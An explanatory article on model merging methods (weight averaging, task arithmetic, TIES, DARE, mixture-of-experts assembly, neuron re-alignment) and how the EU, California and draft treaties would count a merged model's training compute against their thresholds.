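# Merging separately trained AI models under compute thresholds

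## Compute thresholds and the ways models can be merged

Model merging combines the weights of two or more separately trained AI models into one model. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law or treaty imposes duties on a developer or forbids the training. The European Union and California both have laws with such thresholds, and several draft treaties on advanced AI would set their own. A threshold is easy to apply when one company trains one model from start to finish. It is harder to apply to a merged model, because nearly all the computation went into training the original models, possibly at different companies, and the merging itself can take very little.

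### Weights, training and FLOP

A neural network is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, in a fixed arrangement, called its architecture. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses its weights to calculate a prediction of the next token. During training, a computer compares each prediction with the actual next token, works out which way to move each weight to improve the prediction, and moves all the weights a little. It repeats this for trillions of tokens.

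Developers train models in stages. In pre-training, the long first stage, a model gains general knowledge from a large and varied body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as medical questions or computer code. It used to take much less computation than pre-training. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put it at around 1% of the pre-training computation, and at 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Later stages have since grown. In 2025, writers from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimated that the computation for reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems at length, was rising tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total.

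That total is the model's training compute. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. The law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. The thresholds in the laws discussed here apply to total FLOP, not FLOP per second.

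For an ordinary language model there is a simple estimate, which the European Commission (2025) gives in its guidelines for AI developers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting operations. For each token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition on the way to the guess, which makes two. Working backwards from the error to the adjustments takes roughly twice as much, so four more. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

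6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

One can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its peak. Training the 8-billion-parameter model in a week would take about 3,800 of those chips at peak speed, or twice as many at the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its own examples. The Commission accepts either method and allows an error of 30%, so the second digit of a compute figure means little.

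### Why regulators count operations

Regulators use training compute as a proxy for a model's potential for harm. Researchers have found fairly smooth relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its loss, which measures how wrong its guesses are. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater potential for harm, but each of these correlations is weaker than the one before. For example, early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then improved abruptly, although nothing in the loss curve indicated that they would.

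Measuring compute also has practical advantages over measuring capability directly. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a threshold spares universities and small firms. A California Legislature bill analysis defends the state's threshold on the grounds that companies that reach it spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

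Heim and Koessler also list as an advantage that compute is relatively hard to circumvent, since a developer who trains with less of it generally ends up with a weaker and so less risky model. This is a good argument about models trained as a whole, but it depends on the regulator counting the operations that made the model capable. Whether the regulator does so for a merged model depends on the counting rule.

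Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability even without merging. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, and some kinds of training add far more capability per operation than others. Epoch AI gives the example of o1-high, a 2024 reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48%. The reasoning training behind the gain probably used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, although o1-high also spent longer on each answer. Heim and Koessler want thresholds to serve only as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination.

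Compute thresholds differ by orders of magnitude, and exceeding them has different consequences. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, the lowest training cap among the main proposals. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and hence poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps determine whether a model is general-purpose (European Commission, *General FAQ*). California's law of September 2025, SB 53, applies to models above 10^26 FLOP, a total that includes fine-tuning and other "material modifications" as well as the original training,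 according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

| Text | Threshold (FLOP) | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| EU guidelines | 10^23 | Indication that a model is general-purpose, if it also generates language, images or video |
| Draft treaty, Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Prohibition of the training |
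| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, evaluate, mitigate and secure |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency duties for "frontier models" |

Other treaty proposals are more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals with explicit limits, whose strict caps range from 10^24 to 10^27. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reporting above 10^26, until President Trump revoked the order.

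The EU's threshold of 10^25 currently matters most in practice. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the consolidated text of July 2026 still has 10^25.

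### Two models under one limit

Suppose the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP applies, and two developers each train a model like the one above, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Each model takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which is under the cap. Someone then averages the two models' weights. For each weight, a computer adds two numbers and halves the result, which comes to 16 billion operations for the whole model. Training either of the original models took about 45 trillion times as many operations.

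If only the merging counts, the merged model's training compute is practically zero. If the parents' compute counts, it is 1.44 × 10^24, which puts the merged model over the cap even though no single training process exceeded it. The EU's guidelines count the compute used to train the weights being merged. The answer is less clear under a rule that covers only "training runs", since a run normally means one process of adjusting weights by learning, and averaging involves no learning.

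This merged model is not necessarily as good as one trained with 1.44 × 10^24 FLOP. If the two developers trained their models independently from scratch, plain averaging would most likely produce a useless model. The sum counts the compute used to train the parents. How much of the resulting capability the merged model keeps depends on the merging method and on how the parents are related.

### The families of method

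Weight averaging is the simplest way to merge models. Each weight of the merged model is the mean of the parents' corresponding weights, or a weighted mean if one parent should count for more. The merged model is the same size as a parent and takes the same compute to run. The parents usually need identical architectures and a shared ancestor, an earlier model from which they were all trained further. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe how the practice grew out of averaging successive snapshots of one model during its training, which developers still do. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* reports improving models this way, the largest with more than 100 billion parameters. Counting the compute is straightforward for these snapshots because they come from a single training process, but it becomes harder when the parents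 were trained separately.

Assembling a mixture-of-experts keeps more of each parent model intact. Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of blocks, each with two main parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens in the text. The feed-forward layer then processes each token on its own. It multiplies the numbers that represent the token by a large grid of weights, applies a simple function that damps some of the results, and multiplies by a second grid. In a mixture-of-experts, a block has several feed-forward layers, called experts, side by side. A small network called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The block then adds up their outputs in proportion to the scores. Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts from the French company Mistral AI, has eight experts and uses two per token.

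Developers train many mixture-of-experts models from scratch, but they can also build one by combining the experts from separately trained parent models, averaging the parents' attention weights, and adding a new router. Because the router is untrained, the merged model normally needs some further training, though possibly little compared with what the parents received. The merged model is larger than any parent but not proportionally slower, because most experts are not used for any given token. The formula for training compute must therefore count only the parameters used per token. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model from 2024, uses 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters per token, so counting all of them would overstate its training compute about elevenfold.

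Upcycling grows one trained model into a larger one. Typically a developer copies each feed-forward layer several times, treats the copies as experts, adds a router and continues training. The copies start out identical and gradually diverge. Upcycling poses the same accounting problem as merging, although with a single parent it is not strictly merging. If a developer upcycles the 8-billion-parameter model above and trains it with another 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the new model's training compute is 5 × 10^23 FLOP if the old training doesn't count, which is below the draft treaty's cap, and 1.22 × 10^24 FLOP if it does, which is above the cap.

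Distillation can look like merging, but no weights pass between the models. Instead, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", usually the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The two can have quite different architectures. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and, by Epoch AI's figures, about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Most policies count only the student's training, and the EU guidelines explicitly exclude the compute that trained the teacher. So in the EU, a parent model's training compute counts if its weights go into the new model but not if only its outputs are used, even when the capability passed on is similar. This distinction is defensible on practical grounds, since weights are a definite thing to trace, but it doesn't separate safe models from dangerous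 ones.

Several models can also be run together while remaining separate. In an ensemble, every model answers and a program combines the answers. In other set-ups, a program picks one model for each request. An ensemble of five models takes about five times as much compute to run as one of its members, whereas a single model made by averaging the five takes the same compute as one member. Running models together also creates no new set of weights for a threshold to apply to, and it is unclear how a rule about the training compute of *a model* would apply to a collection of them.

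### What needs settling

Papers on merging often report that the merged model outperforms each of its parents. For setting a threshold, this is weak evidence of how much capability merging recovers, because each parent had only part of the compute. A more informative test compares the merged model with a single model trained using the same total compute. For the two 8-billion-parameter parents, that total is 1.44 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train perhaps an 8-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens or a 16-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion. The choice between these can affect the result, so a careful experiment has to justify it. If the merged model performs as well as the single model, separate training is a real substitute for one large run, and a threshold that ignores the parents fails to cover models it was meant to cover. If the merged model does no better than a parent, ignoring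 the parents makes the threshold very little weaker. The number of parents also matters, since two only double the total, while it takes ten, each just under the EU's limit, to approach California's.

If a law or treaty counts a merged model's training compute by adding up the parents' totals, the training of any shared ancestor is counted once for each parent descended from it. Counting only new training ignores most of what made the model capable. California's "material modifications" might cover a merge, though it is unclear which parent the merge would be modifying. The consequences of a miscount depend on the rule. Under the EU's Act, an undercounted model escapes some evaluation and reporting, though the Commission can still designate it as a systemic risk on other grounds. Under a treaty that bans training above the cap, an undercount could allow the kind of model the treaty is meant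 to prevent.

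## Averaging models fine-tuned from the same base

Most published merges combine several fine-tuned versions of one base model, so the parents' weights differ only by what the fine-tuning changed. Merging still loses some of what each parent learned. Researchers have spent several years measuring this loss, and their results look better or worse depending on what they compare the merged model with.

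### Means and task vectors

For N parents, the plain mean is:

θ_merged = (θ_1 + θ_2 + … + θ_N) / N

Here θ stands for a model's whole list of weights. In a weighted mean, the parents' shares add up to one.

The base model doesn't appear in this formula. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, rewrote merging in terms of changes from the base. They defined a parent's task vector as its fine-tuned weights minus the base weights:

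τ_i = θ_i − θ_base

To merge several parents, they added up the task vectors, multiplied the sum by a scaling factor λ, and added the result to the base:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ(τ_1 + τ_2 + … + τ_N)

Adding λ times the sum of the parents' task vectors to the base model gives back the parent when there is one parent and λ = 1. With N parents and λ = 1/N, it gives the plain mean. A larger λ keeps more of each parent's change, but the combined change may be too large, so the researchers chose λ by testing values on held-out data. Subtracting a task vector moves the model away from what the fine-tuning taught.

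A task vector is useful for applying a compute threshold because it separates what a parent model's own training contributed from what the parent inherited. Everything in the merged model that doesn't come from a task vector comes from the base.

### When parents change a weight in opposite directions

Suppose a base model has four weights. One developer fine-tunes it on computer code to make parent A, and another fine-tunes it on medical questions to make parent B.

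| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.50 |
| Change in A | +0.40 | +0.30 | +0.02 | 0 |
| Change in B | 0 | −0.50 | −0.04 | +0.20 |
| Plain mean of A and B | 1.20 | 0.50 | −0.31 | 0.60 |
| Task vectors added, λ = 1 | 1.40 | 0.40 | −0.32 | 0.70 |
| TIES, larger half of changes kept, λ = 1 | 1.40 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.70 |

Only A's training changed weight 1, but the plain mean halves that change. Adding the task vectors at full strength preserves it. Neither method works well for weight 2, which is 0.90 in A and 0.10 in B. The two changes largely cancel, leaving the weight near its base value, which suits neither skill.

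Two popular methods, TIES and DARE, try to reduce this interference. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) describes both. TIES first trims each task vector, keeping the largest changes and setting the rest to zero. In the example, keeping half leaves A's changes to weights 1 and 2 and B's changes to weights 2 and 4. TIES then adds up the remaining changes to each weight and takes the sign of the total. For weight 2, the total is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, so the sign is negative. Finally, it averages only the changes with that sign (for weight 2, just B's −0.50), multiplies the average by λ and adds the result to the base.

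TIES therefore avoids cancellation by discarding A's change to weight 2 and giving that weight exactly the value it had in B. If A's coding skill depended on that weight, the merged model is worse at code.

DARE instead removes changes at random and scales up the rest so that the expected change stays the same. If it keeps half of them, A's change of +0.40 to weight 1 becomes either 0 or +0.80. For weight 2, there is still a one-in-four chance that both changes are kept and conflict, and the same chance that both are removed. This would be too risky in a model with four weights, but it can work in one with billions, provided that fine-tuning spreads each skill over so many small changes that the model can do without a large share of them. Researchers then either add up the thinned task vectors or merge them with TIES, a combination known as DARE-TIES.

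### What to compare a merged model with

When a paper reports that merging works, it may be using any of three baselines, and papers often move between them without much warning.

The best parent is the easiest baseline for a merged model to beat. If one parent is good at code and another at medicine, a merge that is fairly good at both can have a higher average score than either parent without having learned anything new.

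Comparing the merged model with each expert on that expert's own task is more demanding, because every comparison is with a different specialist. A good result shows that one set of weights can hold the experts' skills. However, each expert, like the best parent, was trained with only part of the total compute.

The remaining baseline, usually called a multitask or pooled model, is a single model trained on all the parents' data. It is the relevant baseline for a compute threshold, but only if it uses the same compute as the parents combined, which few papers check.

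### Results against the parents

The best-known early result comes from *Model soups* (2022), in which Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, 72 times on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. They varied settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers routinely do this and keep only the best model, but Wortsman and colleagues averaged the models instead.

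The plain mean of all 72 models classified 79.97% of the test photographs correctly, slightly worse than the best single model at 80.38%. A more selective method, the "greedy soup", reached 81.03%. It ranks the models by their accuracy on held-out images, then goes down the list, adding each model to the average only if accuracy doesn't fall. On altered test sets, such as sketches in place of photographs, the greedy soup raised average accuracy from 47.83% to 50.75%. It also raised a much larger image model's accuracy on ImageNet from 90.78% to 90.94%, a record at the time.

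These gains are useful to developers who already have the models and would otherwise discard them. But averaging is a poor way to turn compute into capability, since 71 extra fine-tunes added 0.65 percentage points on the main test. The parents all trained on the same photographs, so they had no separate knowledge to pool, and the relevant comparison for a compute threshold would have been a single run that was much longer or better planned.

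Developers have since used merging to build commercial models. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a 111-billion-parameter model for businesses that the company built by merging at two stages. Cohere first trained a general model to follow instructions. It fine-tuned six copies of this model to specialise in code, safety, mathematics, multilingual use, answering from retrieved documents, and long texts, then merged the six with a weighted mean. From the merged model it trained six more experts by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and merged those too. Cohere then gave the model a last round of ordinary training, which it calls polishing.

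On average, the merged model scored 1.8% below the experts on their own tasks. Most scores stayed within 2.5% of the best expert's, and code scores fell the most. A few more training steps at a low learning rate raised many scores to the experts' level or above. Cohere chose the averaging weights by hand, trying many combinations. It also tried task vectors and another more complex method, but neither significantly improved on the weighted mean.

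Cohere got these results partly by making the experts easy to merge. It added a little data from other domains to each expert's training, and found that even small differences in formatting between experts could cause problems. It concluded that consistency between experts mattered more than maximizing each one's performance. Developers who had not coordinated would not have this advantage. Polishing the merged model also helped a good deal. In blind comparisons on coding questions, human judges preferred the merged model to OpenAI's GPT-4o 30.0% of the time before polishing and 46.8% after, counting each tie as half a win.

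Cohere had organisational reasons to merge, because its teams could work in parallel, each with its own data and methods, and rebalance the result without retraining. Command A is good evidence that one model can hold six specialisms with little loss. However, Cohere compared the merged model with the experts, not with a model trained on their pooled data, so the results don't show whether joint training would have produced a better model.

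### What each extra parent adds

If merging really did add up compute, a merge of ten parents should be much better than a merge of five. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested this on a large scale. They took Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. At each size they fine-tuned nine experts, in five branches of mathematics, three sciences and code. They then merged the experts in many different combinations and by several methods, making 10,866 merged models, and measured the loss of each on held-out text. One formula fitted the average results closely:

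L = L_* + B·N^(−β) + A_0·N^(−γ) / (k + b)

N is the size of the base model, k is the number of experts in the merge, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The first two terms make up a floor, the loss that remains however many experts are merged, which falls as the base gets larger. Only the last term shrinks as experts are added, quickly at first and then very slowly. If b is close to zero, going from one expert to two removes about half of that term's one-expert value, going from four to five removes about a twentieth, and going from eight to nine removes about a seventy-second.

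Merging five experts gave about 85% of the improvement from merging all nine, and merging six gave about 90%. With all nine merged, average loss was 0.739 for the 0.5-billion-parameter base model and 0.430 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The choice of merging method mattered less and less. At 32 billion parameters and eight experts, plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE differed by about 2% at most.

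Wang and colleagues also explain why the returns diminish. Each expert's task vector consists of a part common to all the experts and its own deviation. Averaging k task vectors preserves the common part, while the variance of the deviations falls in proportion to 1/k. Near the base model, loss rises roughly with that variance, so the excess loss also falls as 1/k. As k grows, the merged model approaches the base plus the common part. The improvement stops at that point, because adding more experts of the same kind reduces the variance but doesn't move the model further from the base.

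Each step of a longer training run can move the weights further, so the run isn't tied to a fixed average as a merge is. If the formula holds more widely, adding up the parents' compute therefore overstates a merged model's capability, and the overstatement grows with the number of parents. It may not hold more widely, because all the experts were small fine-tunes made to one recipe, and Wang and colleagues expect the constants to change with longer or better expert training. The formula also describes loss, not performance on tasks. In their tests on two Llama models, benchmark scores rose until about three experts and then flattened, earlier than the loss did.

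They also say that merging comes close to multitask fine-tuning while using negligible GPU-hours. The GPU-hours can be negligible only for the merging step, because the nine experts had to be trained first, on about as much data as the multitask model needs. The claim leaves out that training, as does a compute threshold that ignores the parent models.

### Results against one model trained on all the data

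A 2024 study by Yadav and colleagues is among the few to include a pooled model. The team used PaLM-2, a Google language model, in sizes from 1 to 64 billion parameters. They fine-tuned experts for eight kinds of task, such as summarising, answering questions and judging sentiment, from two bases: the plain pre-trained model and a version that had already been instruction-tuned, or given general training in following written instructions. They ran 384 merging experiments with two to eight experts each, and trained multitask models on a mixture of the tasks for comparison.

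The table gives their results for eight experts merged by task arithmetic. A score of 1 means the merged model does as well as the separate experts on the trained tasks, or as well as the base model on new tasks, which none of the experts had trained on.

| Base model | Merged, trained tasks | Multitask, trained tasks | Merged, new tasks | Multitask, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, 1B | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
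| Instruction-tuned, 8B | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| Instruction-tuned, 24B | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Instruction-tuned, 64B | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| Pre-trained only, 1B | 0.39 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Pre-trained only, 8B | 0.42 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.62 |
| Pre-trained only, 24B | 0.46 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.51 |
| Pre-trained only, 64B | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.35 | 1.72 |

In these figures, the multitask model beats the merged one in all but two comparisons. Its lead is modest with instruction-tuned bases but often very large with plain pre-trained ones. The exceptions are a tie at 24 billion parameters and a win for the merged model on new tasks with the largest instruction-tuned base. That win is the only result here that supports the study's most striking claim, that large merged models can generalise better than multitask ones.

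Yadav and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning arranges the weights so that different skills interfere less. The way the score is defined may be a second, simpler reason. A score of 0.93 means 93% of the experts' performance, not 93% of the improvement from fine-tuning. An instruction-tuned base can already do much of what these tasks require, so a merged model would score well even if it kept little of the experts' training. The plain base can do much less, so more of the score has to come from the task vectors, and the merged model performs poorly.

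An experiment on memorising new facts allows a cleaner test, because the base model had learned little of the material beforehand. In *MEMO*, Quek, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a small "memory model" on questions and answers generated from a set of documents. A larger model, which they leave unchanged, then queries the memory model and produces a final answer. For the merging test they used ten books and film scripts with 293 test questions. They split the generated material into two halves of about 640,000 question-answer pairs, fine-tuned a separate copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on each half, and merged the two copies in 14 ways. They compared the merged models with a copy trained on both halves together.

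| Larger model | No memory model | Best merge | Trained on pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.35% | 15.81% | 26.85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.62% | 34.47% | 53.58% |

The best merge kept about half of the pooled model's improvement over the score with no memory model when tested with Qwen, and under a third with Gemini. These figures slightly overstate how well merging works, because Quek and colleagues picked the best of the 14 merges using the same test questions. The best merge used TIES, and the worst scored 7.85%, so the finding that methods converge doesn't extend to every merge of two parent models.

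Quek and colleagues present the result as a trade-off in which merging takes 48 GPU-hours and retraining takes 72. The figure of 72 assumes that the documents arrive in two batches, and it includes 24 GPU-hours for training a model on the first batch alone. The developer discards that model when the second batch arrives. Training once on the pooled data takes about 48 GPU-hours, the same as training the two parents. For the purposes of a threshold, the two methods therefore use about the same compute, at least for fine-tuning, and merging performs much worse.

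The merged model may not have beaten its own parents. If one parent, used alone, matched the pooled model on questions about its own half of the documents and did no better than having no memory model on the rest, it would average about 16% with Qwen and 40% with Gemini. That is slightly above the merged model in one case and well above it in the other. This is only an estimate, the test was small, and recalling facts from particular books may be unusually difficult for averaged models. But together with the results for PaLM-2's plain bases, it suggests that averaging works best when the parents' separate training contributed least, while someone trying to combine large amounts of compute would need the opposite.

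### How little compute these merges combine

The two fine-tunes in the MEMO experiment together added less than 1% to the compute used to train their base model. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in the number format they used. Even if each reported hour means an hour on a machine with eight such chips, the two fine-tunes took less than 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP in total. Pre-training a 14-billion-parameter model on just 2 trillion tokens, which is few by current standards, takes about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

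The other experiments are similar. Yadav and colleagues trained most of their experts for 2,000 steps, starting from models that had already been through pre-training and up to 60,000 steps of instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues used about 20,000 training examples for each science. When such a merged model is very capable, most of its capability comes from the one large training run that all its parents share.

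The compute attributed to a merged model depends heavily on whether the parents' shared pre-training is counted once or once per parent. If each fine-tune uses 1% of the base model's pre-training compute, a rough figure from Heim and Koessler (2024), then merging six parents gives a total of 1.06 times the pre-training compute under the first rule and 6.06 times under the second. To cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the merged model would need a base above about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP under the first rule, but 1.7 × 10^24 would be enough under the second. Nothing in the experiments suggests that merging six light fine-tunes produces a model comparable to one trained with anywhere near six times the compute.

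Command A is a more extreme case because Cohere merged twice. Each of the six first-stage experts includes all of the pre-training, and each of the six second-stage experts descends from a merge of the first six. Adding up the parents' full compute totals at both merges would count the pre-training 36 times.

Fine-tuning may not always take so little compute. Reinforcement learning already takes a growing share of training compute, and six experts each trained with it at length would add much more compute to a merge than the parent models in these experiments did. Their weights would probably also have moved further from the base and from one another. Whether averaging would still work depends on how far apart two models can drift before their average is no longer usable.

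## Why averaging needs a shared ancestor, and what that reveals

Averaging usually fails when the parents started training from different random weights, even if they have the same architecture and training data and perform equally well. Developers who want to pool compute by averaging therefore need to start from the same model. This shared origin leaves a trace in the parents' weights that an inspector can test for.

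### The same network in a different order

Networks A and B below each have one input x, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies x by its incoming weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The network then multiplies each neuron's result by that neuron's outgoing weight and adds the two products to get the output. Network B has the same two neurons as network A, listed in the opposite order.

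| | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output for x = 3 | Output for x = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1, −1 | 2, 5 | 6 | 15 |
| Network B | −1, 1 | 5, 2 | 6 | 15 |
| Average | 0, 0 | 3.5, 3.5 | 0 | 0 |

A and B give the same output for every input. Averaging them cancels the incoming weights, so the averaged model's output is always zero. Swapping B's neurons back before averaging would have given A.

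This freedom to reorder neurons is called permutation symmetry. If W₁ holds a layer's incoming weights, W₂ its outgoing weights, σ is the simple function applied to each neuron, and P is a matrix that shuffles the neurons, then

W₂ σ(W₁x) = (W₂Pᵀ) σ(PW₁x)

A layer of n neurons can be ordered in n! ways, and each layer can be reordered independently. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10^3498 equivalent versions of a small network with three layers of 512 neurons each, compared with perhaps 10^82 atoms in the observable universe.

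The function each neuron learns depends on the random starting weights. Two independent training runs will almost never produce the same ordering of functions, so averaging the two models mixes unrelated neurons. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because, as Song and Zheng explain, it largely preserves the function each neuron learned in pre-training. Neuron 700 in one fine-tuned model still corresponds to neuron 700 in another model fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model.

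### How much shared training is enough

Researchers measure the damage from averaging with the loss barrier. They move in a straight line from one model's weights to the other's, measure the loss along the way, and compare the highest value with the parents' average loss:

barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

Here L is the loss and λ runs from 0 to 1, with the plain mean at ½. If the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly mode connected, and any weighted mean of them works about as well as they do.

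Song and Zheng also give an upper limit of Kd²/8 on how far the plain mean's loss can exceed the parents' average, where d is the distance between the two lists of weights and K reflects how sharply the loss surface can curve. The limit is low for lightly fine-tuned siblings, but usually too high to be informative for models with different starts. Distant models can still merge well. A and B are far apart in weights, but they merge perfectly once their neurons are in the same order.

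In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) ran the classic experiment on how much shared training is needed. They trained an image network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy on the same data in a different random order. They then measured the classification error along the line between the two copies' weights. When they made the copies before any training, so that both began with identical random weights, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing in every network but the smallest. The copies therefore needed some shared training as well as identical starting weights.

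Frankle and colleagues counted averaging as successful if error rose by less than two percentage points. By that measure, the copies needed to share only the first 1.5% of training for VGG-16, 3% for ResNet-20, 16% for Inception-v3 and 20% for ResNet-50. The results were the same when the researchers gave the copies of VGG-16 and ResNet-20 a full-length training run after the split. Having less time to drift apart therefore does not explain why copies of these two networks merged better when they split later.

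Unlike light fine-tunes, these copies shared at most a fifth of their training, so most of each one's compute was separate. If large language models behave the same way, the need for a shared ancestor restricts who can merge models much more than it restricts how much separate compute they can contribute. However, these were small image networks by current standards, and both copies were trained on the same data. Models trained on different data are more likely to diverge. Branch-Train-Merge trains language-model experts separately but starts them all from a common seed model.

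### Merging models with different starts

If scrambled neurons were the whole problem, reordering them would remove the need for a shared ancestor. Ainsworth and colleagues tried three ways of doing this: matching neurons that respond similarly to the same inputs, matching neurons with similar weights, and searching directly for the order that gave the merged model the lowest loss. The search worked best but took a lot of computation. Matching weights did nearly as well, took seconds to minutes, and needed no data.

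They were the first to merge two independently trained ResNets with no barrier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but this worked only when the networks were much wider than usual. On the larger ImageNet set, the barrier fell by 67%. They also trained two networks on different, deliberately unbalanced parts of another image set. The merged network had a lower loss than either parent on the combined data, but not higher accuracy, and it did worse than a single network trained on all the data.

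Merging more than two models this way is harder. Git Re-Basin aligns each model in turn to the mean of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this mean may itself be a bad model, and proposes merging the models in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, which takes more compute.

Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, reorder neurons so that the two networks interfere with each other as little as possible, rather than to line up similar neurons. Ideally, one network's signals have no effect when they pass through the other's weights, so the merged network runs both computations side by side. They then add the weights, because averaging would shrink the signals further at every layer.

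In one test, Ito and colleagues trained two ResNets sixteen times wider than normal, each on a different half of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The merged network classified 83.25% of images correctly, against 79.51% for an ensemble of the two. Aligning the networks by matching their weights did worse than not aligning them. The task was made easier by giving the merged network only five outputs, each covering one class from each half, so it did not have to tell the two halves apart. The method also benefits from spare capacity, and merging improved as the networks got wider. A language model that makes full use of its size may have less room for a second one, and the researchers have not yet tried merging language models.

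### Aligning language models

Two similar transformers can have different weights for reasons other than the order of their neurons. Each block passes on a list of numbers for every token, and one can rotate the coordinates of that list without changing what the model computes, provided that one adjusts every block's weights to match. This is like turning the axes on a map and rewriting all the positions. The weights inside attention can be changed in similar ways. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) used the rotation to merge models in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. They first matched the two models' weights, then trained the rotation and reordering to lower the merged model's loss. This eliminated the barrier between small image transformers and greatly reduced it between small language models.

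Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended this to models with up to 7 billion parameters. They adjusted both parents at once instead of fitting one to the other, which made good alignments easier to find. For language models, a barrier of b multiplies perplexity by e^b. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

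| Pair of language models | Barrier without alignment | Barrier after alignment | Remaining increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-layer GPT-2 style (Theus and colleagues) | 4.35 | 0.41 | 1.5 times |
| Pythia-160M (Li and Shen) | 6.28 | 0.18 | 1.2 times |
| Pythia-6.9B (Li and Shen) | 3.74 | 0.18 | 1.2 times |
| Hugging Face 1.8B (Li and Shen) | 7.50 | 0.55 | 1.7 times |
| OLMo-7B (Li and Shen) | 8.10 | 1.53 | 4.6 times |

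The Pythia pairs merged well, but a single developer, EleutherAI, trained both models in each pair on the same collection of text, with repeated passages removed for one of them. The two Hugging Face models had different training data and merged less well. OLMo-7B merged even less well, so size alone doesn't explain the differences.

The barriers probably understate the damage as well. Li and Shen trained the alignment on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity on other text from the same set. After alignment, a nine-to-one mixture of the two Pythia-6.9B models had a perplexity of 9.72, while the parents scored about 13. The mixture had most likely adapted to Wikipedia, an advantage the parents didn't have.

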